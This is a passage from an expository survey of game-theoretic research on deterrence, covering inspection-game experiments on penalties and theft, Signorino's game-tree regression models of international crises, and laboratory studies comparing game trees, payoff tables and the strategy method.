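They suggest this may help explain why violence rose in Mexico after President Felipe Calderón began a campaign against drug trafficking at the end of 2006. Before the campaign, crime organisations may have restrained themselves in the hope that the government would leave them alone. This explanation is speculative, since a crackdown can increase violence in many other ways, for instance by setting off fights over who replaces an arrested leader.

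Tsebelis kept to the claim. *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis 1993) presents two more models in which penalties change only the behaviour of the police, one where each side is unsure of the other's payoffs and one where each has many strategies. His 1989 argument for many strategies has a gap, because it relies on the false statement that a two-player game without a pure equilibrium has only one mixed equilibrium. In one counterexample, two players each choose one of two rooms and one side of a coin. They play Matching Pennies if they choose the same room, and both lose 10 if they don't. This game has no pure equilibrium, but it has a mixed one in each room. When there are several equilibria, a new penalty might move the players from one to another.

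### Experiments with thieves and inspectors

Crime statistics don't settle whether heavier penalties deter offences. In 1989 Tsebelis cited a review for the National Academy of Sciences that had found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter. But governments often raise penalties because crime is rising, which can hide a deterrent effect, and later field studies have produced conflicting results. Rauhut therefore proposed a laboratory test in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009).

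*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports two experiments at the University of Leipzig with 196 participants. The participants first earned money in a quiz. The computer then made half of them potential thieves and half inspectors for 30 rounds, with new groups of two thieves and two inspectors each round. Each thief could take money from the other, which gained the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. Each inspector could pay 5 points to check on one thief and received 10 for catching a theft. Nobody saw the others' choices until the round was over.

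The fine was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. One experiment began with the low fine and the other with the high fine, to separate the effect of the fine from the effect of practice. In the mixed equilibrium, the higher fine should cut inspections from 83 to 20 per cent and leave theft at 50 per cent.

| | Predicted with a fine of 6 | Observed | Predicted with a fine of 25 | Observed |
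|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 83% | Fewer | 20% | More |
| Theft | 50% | More | 50% | Less |

Inspectors checked less when the fine was higher, which Tsebelis predicted and a model with a fixed chance of inspection would not. But theft also fell, and the fine affected theft more than inspections. The results therefore support the simultaneous model's prediction about inspections, but not its prediction that theft would stay the same. The thieves' behaviour makes sense given that the inspectors adjusted too little to the change in the fine. Inspections were rare enough for theft to be profitable with the low fine, but common enough to make it unprofitable with the high fine.

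A heavier fine could deter perfectly rational thieves if inspectors had to commit to an inspection rate that thieves could see. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people are only partly rational, but this goes too far as a general claim because all their participants chose without seeing the other side's choice.

A newer experiment found that inspectors reacted in the opposite way. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) put 675 people into groups of three, in which one member could take a donation meant for the German Red Cross. Another member, the enforcer, saw the size of the fine and then chose a chance of detection between 25 and 85 per cent, with higher chances costing more. The potential thief saw the fine but not the chance of detection. Enforcers chose a higher chance of detection for higher fines when a participant had chosen the fine.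 When a computer had picked the fine at random, its size did not affect their choice.

This is only indirect evidence against Tsebelis, since enforcers received no money for catching anyone and must have had other reasons for paying to check. The potential thieves' guesses are more informative about commitment. Friehe and colleagues paid them for correctly guessing the chance of detection, and their average guess was about the same whatever the fine, even when enforcers were checking more. An inspector that wants the benefits of commitment therefore has to let people see how often it checks, because it can't rely on them to infer frequent checks from a heavy fine.

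## What do crisis records and laboratory experiments show about the order of moves?

Researchers who study deterrence statistically usually look through past crises for circumstances that made an attack or a war more likely. They typically use logit regression, which estimates how much each variable, such as the balance of troops, raises or lowers the odds of a yes-or-no event. An ordinary logit does not represent who moves first or what anyone expects. It adds up the effects of the variables, and each variable can change the odds in only one direction.

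Signorino (1999), in *Strategic Interaction and the Statistical Analysis of International Conflict*, argued that this structure doesn't match the theories researchers were using it to test. If an attacker's choice depends on the response it expects, a variable that affects only the defender's willingness to fight also affects the chance of an attack. The direction of that effect depends on the attacker's own payoffs. Signorino therefore built the regression from a game tree.

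### A regression built from a tree

The simplest version uses the tree of the threat game. Each option's payoff has a part the analyst can estimate and a random part, which may represent mistakes in choosing. Signorino (2003), in *Structure and Uncertainty in Discrete Choice Models*, also considers randomness from private information about payoffs and from differences between cases that the players can see but the analyst can't.

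The random parts turn each choice into a probability. In the logit version, if one option is worth *d* more than the other, the player picks it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which is 50 per cent when *d* is 0 and 88 per cent when *d* is 2. As in backward induction, the analyst starts with the last move and uses the defender's payoffs to calculate the chance that it will fight. The attacker uses that chance to work out what an attack is worth, and this value determines the chance of an attack. The chance of war is the chance of an attack multiplied by the chance that the defender then fights.

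Suppose the attacker gets 2 from a concession, −2 from a war and 0 from refraining. The chances then depend on how much the defender prefers fighting to conceding:

| Defender's payoff from fighting, minus its payoff from conceding | Defender fights if attacked | Attack | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 82% | 10% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 88% | 18% | 16% |

As the defender becomes more willing to fight, attacks become rarer, but war first becomes more likely and then less likely. A weak-willed defender gives in and a resolute one deters attack, so wars happen mostly at intermediate levels of resolve. An ordinary logit of war on the defender's resolve can't fit this pattern, because its predicted probability of war can't rise and then fall as resolve increases.

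To fit the model to real crises, the analyst writes each payoff as a weighted sum of variables, such as troop numbers and trade. A computer then searches for the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable.

In Signorino's 1999 simulations, logit estimates led to wrong conclusions about data from a tree of this kind. He also reanalysed a game-theoretic model of war by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman, and found at best modest support for it when the statistics followed the model's sequence of moves.

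### How wrong an ordinary regression can be

Signorino and Yilmaz (2003), in *Strategic Misspecification in Regression Models*, traced the error to omitted terms. They expanded the tree's formula into a series that starts with the variables themselves and continues with their squares, products and higher powers. An ordinary logit includes only the first terms. Because the omitted terms depend on the included variables, leaving them out distorts the estimates, and collecting more data doesn't help. The error disappears only if the attacker ignores how the defender will respond.

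They then simulated 2,000 data sets of 2,000 crises each. Three payoffs varied at random between −2 and 2, and the true weight on each was 1. The outcome variable in the regressions was whether the attacker attacked.

| Payoff | Average estimate using the tree | Average estimate using ordinary logit |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's, from a concession | About 1 | 0.49 |
| Attacker's, from a war | About 1 | 0.49 |
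| Defender's, from a war | About 1 | 0.00 |

A researcher who trusted the logit would conclude that the defender's willingness to fight has no effect on attacks. In a version with a wider range of payoffs, the logit's predicted chance of an attack was sometimes wrong by more than 40 percentage points.

The zero estimate counts less against the logit than it seems to, because it depends on the simulated attackers' preferences. Half of them prefer a war to a concession, so a resolute defender attracts as many attackers as it deters, and the average effect is about zero. Few real governments would rather fight for a province than be handed it. If attackers valued a concession at 1 and a war at −1 on average, Signorino and Yilmaz's approximation implies a logit estimate of about −0.5, which correctly shows that resolve deters. They describe a negative estimate in such cases as the opposite of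 the truth, but they are comparing the effect of resolve on attacks with a weight in the defender's payoff.

Their case is stronger for data that record only whether there was a war, which many studies of conflict use. In such data, the chance of war can both rise and fall with the same variable even when every attacker has ordinary preferences, as in the earlier example.

A researcher could keep the ordinary regression and add the missing squares and products. With six variables, however, this raises the number of estimates from 7 to 28, and adding the third-order terms raises it to 84. Lists of crises rarely contain enough cases to estimate that many terms. Signorino and Yilmaz add that the result would only fit a curve to the data and wouldn't reveal what caused the attacks.

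### Fifty-eight crises

Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, applied the method to crises in which an attacker threatened a third country and a defender tried to protect it. Such deterrence is "extended" because it protects another country, and "immediate" because the two sides have already exchanged threats. Their data, mostly from earlier work by Paul Huth and Bruce Russett, cover 58 crises between 1885 and 1983. The attacker used force in 24 of them.

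Huth had concluded that a defender's nuclear weapons did not affect whether deterrence succeeded. Signorino and Tarar found that they made the defender more willing to fight and the attacker less willing, so deterrence became more likely to succeed. The effect on war was less simple. The next table gives the model's estimates for a defender and protected country whose forces are 0.5, 0.75 or 1.25 times the attacker's. The other conditions are mostly unfavourable to deterrence, although trade and arms transfers also increase from one row to the next.

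| Forces relative to the attacker's | War, defender has no nuclear weapons | War, defender has nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 99% |
| 0.75 | 96% | 76% |
| 1.25 | 24% | 0% |

In the first row, nuclear weapons make a badly outnumbered defender willing to fight but don't stop the attack, so a near-certain surrender becomes a near-certain war. In the last row, they complete a deterrent that was already fairly strong. Adding troops has a similar effect. A government that arms a very weak ally may therefore cause a war that the ally would otherwise have avoided by giving in.

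The exact percentages deserve little trust. The model classifies the attacker's decision correctly in 56 of the 58 crises, compared with 34 for always guessing "no attack". But it has 21 estimated numbers, about one for every three crises, and a model that flexible can fit a short list well without capturing the real causes. Its probabilities are often near 0 or 1, which may be another sign that it fits these particular crises too closely.

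A better test is to predict cases that were left out of the estimation. Signorino and Tarar did this for two border disputes between the Soviet Union and Japan over Manchukuo, a Japanese puppet state in north-east China. In 1937, Soviet forces seized some river islands, Japan matched their troops, and the Soviets withdrew. In 1938, Japan, which was at war with China, sent 10,000 men against 20,000 Soviet troops, and fighting followed. The model, estimated from the other 56 crises, predicted that deterrence would almost certainly succeed in 1937 and that war was 97 per cent likely in 1938.

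This is a good result, but it rests on only two cases, and the tree leaves out an important move. Japan chose how many troops to send, and the historian Martin Blumenson suggested that the Soviet Union timed its 1938 demand for a moment when Japan had few to spare. If so, the contest partly produced the troop balance that is supposed to explain it.

The model also suggests that without nuclear weapons the United States would almost certainly have surrendered Berlin during the Soviet blockade of 1948. But Richard Betts thinks the American nuclear threats were vague and their effect unclear, and John Lewis Gaddis points out that the B-29 bombers sent to Europe couldn't carry atomic bombs. Nobody can observe how the crisis would have ended without nuclear weapons, and data from 57 other crises don't seem to justify near-certainty about it.

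### Starting the tree too late

According to the estimates, a military alliance makes the defender more likely to fight, but it also raises the attacker's payoff from war. In the third row of the table above, adding an alliance raises the chance of war from 24 to 100 per cent. This result depends heavily on where the game tree begins, so it is not by itself a reason for a government to cancel its alliances.

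Signorino and Tarar suspect a selection effect. Attackers know that an ally will probably fight, so those that aren't ready for war never start a crisis, and those that challenge an allied country anyway are unusually determined. Most of an alliance's deterrent effect would then come before the first move in the tree, and the 58 crises would include only the alliances that failed to deter a challenge. A longer tree would include the decision to make a threat, but it would have more outcomes, and estimating it would require many more crises.

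Statisticians use selection models when an earlier process determines which cases are observed. Signorino (2002), in *Strategy and Selection in International Relations*, points out that a model built on a game tree is already a selection model, since the defender's decision is recorded only if the attacker attacked. But the usual selection models seldom allow the first side to anticipate the second side's response.

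### Who chooses the tree?

The main objection to the method is that the analyst has to supply the tree, since the data don't show who could move when or what each side knew. The analyst must also decide which variable belongs in which payoff, because the same variable can't go into all of one side's payoffs. Signorino and Tarar, for instance, put the defender's military preparations in the attacker's payoff from the status quo, following Huth's argument that measured preparations let an attacker back down without losing face. Another analyst could reasonably have put them in the attacker's payoff from war.

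Signorino and Yilmaz accept that a wrong game tree gives wrong estimates. They reply that an ordinary logit also imposes a structure, which they call a "straightjacket", and that researchers wrongly treat it as neutral. Someone without a firm theory could first use flexible methods to find the shape of the relationship between the variables, then look for a game tree that would produce it.

The reply shows that researchers can't avoid assumptions by choosing logit, but it doesn't show that any particular tree is right. A good fit also doesn't show that the moves happened in the assumed order. Signorino and Tarar compared four versions of one tree, based on military forces, interests, reputation and all three together. To test the order of moves, they would also have had to fit a simultaneous game to the same crises.

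A later dispute was about technique. In 2007, Carrubba, Yuen and Zorn proposed that researchers work out from a game how its outcomes should change when a variable changes, then test those predictions with one of three estimators. They presented this as simpler than Signorino's approach, which also begins with a game. Signorino replied in *On Formal Theory and Statistical Methods* (2007) that their method was no simpler and that he and his colleagues had already introduced all three estimators.

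The two-move tree also excludes learning, because the attacker makes its only choice before the defender acts. *Strategic interaction and interstate crises* develops an estimator for longer crises, in which each side has private information, such as its resolve, and learns from the other's actions. An analyst would need an estimator of this kind to study a defender that mobilises troops to look resolute.

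### Showing people a table or a tree

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs and the order of moves, and can therefore change how a game is presented while keeping everything else the same. Schotter, Weigelt and Wilson, in *A Laboratory Investigation of Multiperson Rationality and Presentation Effects* (1994), gave people several two-person games in normal and extensive form. The equilibrium outcomes were the same in both forms, but the presentation significantly changed what people chose. They were much more likely to use and fear empty threats when the game was shown in one stage than in several. Surprisingly, the effect was strongest in the simplest games.

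Cooper and Van Huyck (2003), in *Evidence on the equivalence of the strategic and extensive form representation*, tested a whole class of small games in which players can see earlier moves and the equivalent table is two by two. The threat game belongs to this class. Cooper and Van Huyck, too, found systematic differences between the choices players made in the game tree and in the table.

These results are evidence against the table as a description of how people behave. They don't show whether the table contains everything a rational player needs, because participants may just find the consequences of an attack easier to see in a tree.

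Ordinary mistakes could produce the pattern that Schotter and colleagues found. In the earlier example with private information, the irresolute defender gets −1 by yielding to an attack and −3 by fighting. Suppose this defender faces an attacker who gets 1 if the defender yields and −4 if it fights. Suppose also that both sides make mistakes according to Signorino's formula, and that each correctly anticipates how often the other does.

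| | Defender decides after seeing the attack | Both sides choose plans from the table |
|---|---|---|
| Defender fights, or plans to | 12% | 34% |
| Attacker attacks | 60% | 33% |

A defender who has seen the attack loses 2 by fighting, so it seldom makes that mistake. A defender who chooses a plan in advance loses 2 only if the attack comes, which happens one time in three. Planning to fight therefore lowers its expected payoff by only about 0.7, and the mistake is more common. Because the attacker then faces a greater risk of a fight, it attacks less often, which reduces the expected loss from the mistake further. Van Damme's theorem, which connects proper equilibria of a table with backward induction in the tree, concerns mistakes whose probability shrinks to zero. When mistakes remain common, as they do in laboratories and presumably in crises, the two forms can lead to very different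 behaviour.

People can also play two game trees differently when both have the same payoff table. The economist David Kreps asked in 1990 whether anyone could find such a pair. In *Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form* (1997), Amnon Rapoport reported three experiments that found examples, in games about contributing to a public good, drawing on a shared resource and coordinating with others. The results fit Hammond's point that people treat an earlier move as an advantage even when nobody else can see it.

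### Asking for a complete plan

When a threat works in a deterrence experiment, the experimenter never sees whether the defender would have carried it out, and the historical record has the same gap. The strategy method, which Selten proposed in 1967, addresses this by asking each participant to say in advance what they would do in every situation that might arise. The experimenter then plays out the plans. In the alternative, direct response, participants decide only when their turn comes. If the normal form, a table of complete plans, loses nothing by leaving out the order of moves, the two methods should give the same results.

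In 2011, Jordi Brandts and Gary Charness surveyed experiments that compared two methods: having people state their responses in advance, and having them respond after seeing what the other player did. They found more comparisons without a difference than with one. Punishment was the notable exception, since people tended to punish less when they had to state their response in advance than when someone had just treated them badly.

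That exception matters little for most experiments, but it matters for deterrence because retaliation is a form of punishment. Experiments that ask participants for complete plans may therefore make threats look less credible than they are. Kavka's paradoxes concern a defender who would like to intend retaliation but knows that it won't want to retaliate after an attack. In these experiments, by contrast, people seem to become more willing to retaliate once the offence is real. It is unclear how far this applies to governments, because the stakes in a laboratory are small and cabinets usually have longer to calm down.

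Chen and Schonger (2023), in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method I*, give a theoretical reason for caution. The two methods are equivalent in terms of the money participants can win, but participants may care about other things too. For example, a person might enjoy writing down "retaliate" because it feels brave. That person, like the defender in Vonk and colleagues' deterring game, gets a reward for toughness even if no attack follows. Asking for a plan would then change the payoffs, and therefore the game.

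### Players who think only a few steps ahead

The strategy method raises a further problem if people's reasoning is limited. In the cognitive hierarchy model, level-0 players choose at random and higher-level players respond to lower-level ones. Lin and Palfrey extended this model to game trees in 2024 and found that its predictions can change when the reduced table replaces the tree. In Battigalli's example, a level-1 player takes the safe payoff in the tree but passes in the reduced table.

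More sophisticated players are less sensitive to the change. A level-2 player in the same tree passes unless it thinks that more than 20 in 21 possible partners choose at random.

The same thing can happen with a threat. Suppose a defender under attack first decides whether to concede or retaliate, and then, if retaliating, whether to do so in a limited way or fully. The attacker gains 1 from a concession and loses 0.75 from either kind of retaliation. A defender who chooses at random at each step concedes half the time, so a level-1 attacker expects to gain 0.125 and attacks. The reduced table lists three plans (concede, retaliate in a limited way, or retaliate fully), and a defender who picks one at random concedes only a third of the time. The attacker then expects to lose about 0.17 and refrains.

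Using a tree doesn't fully solve this problem. If the modeller draws the defender's options as a single choice among conceding, limited retaliation and full retaliation, the level-1 attacker refrains in the tree too. The prediction is fragile because it changes when the modeller splits one decision into two, and a real attacker probably wouldn't fear retaliation more just because the list of possible responses was longer. The problem comes mainly from assuming that level-0 players choose each option on a list with equal probability.

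In long games the gap can be large. Suppose each side has three chances to stop an escalation. A player who tosses a coin each time continues all three times with probability 1/8, while one who picks at random from the four plans in the reduced table does so with probability 1/4. Lin and Palfrey documented the problem using data from experiments on the Centipede game, in which players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. They concluded that the strategy method isn't valid for testing their model, because people normally choose among reduced plans under that method.

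According to Battigalli's analysis, only the merging of plans changes the predictions, so experimenters could remedy this by asking participants what they would do at every point, including points their own earlier choices rule out. This would be tedious, and participants might find some of the questions absurd.

The problem doesn't arise if nobody moves more than once on any path through the tree, because there are then no equivalent plans to merge. This is true of the threat game and of the two-by-two games that Cooper and Van Huyck used. A cognitive hierarchy model therefore predicts no difference between table and tree in their experiment, and can't explain the differences they found. A better candidate explanation is that players make a mistake less often when it would reduce their payoff more, which can lead them to play even the two-move threat game differently as a table than as a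 tree.
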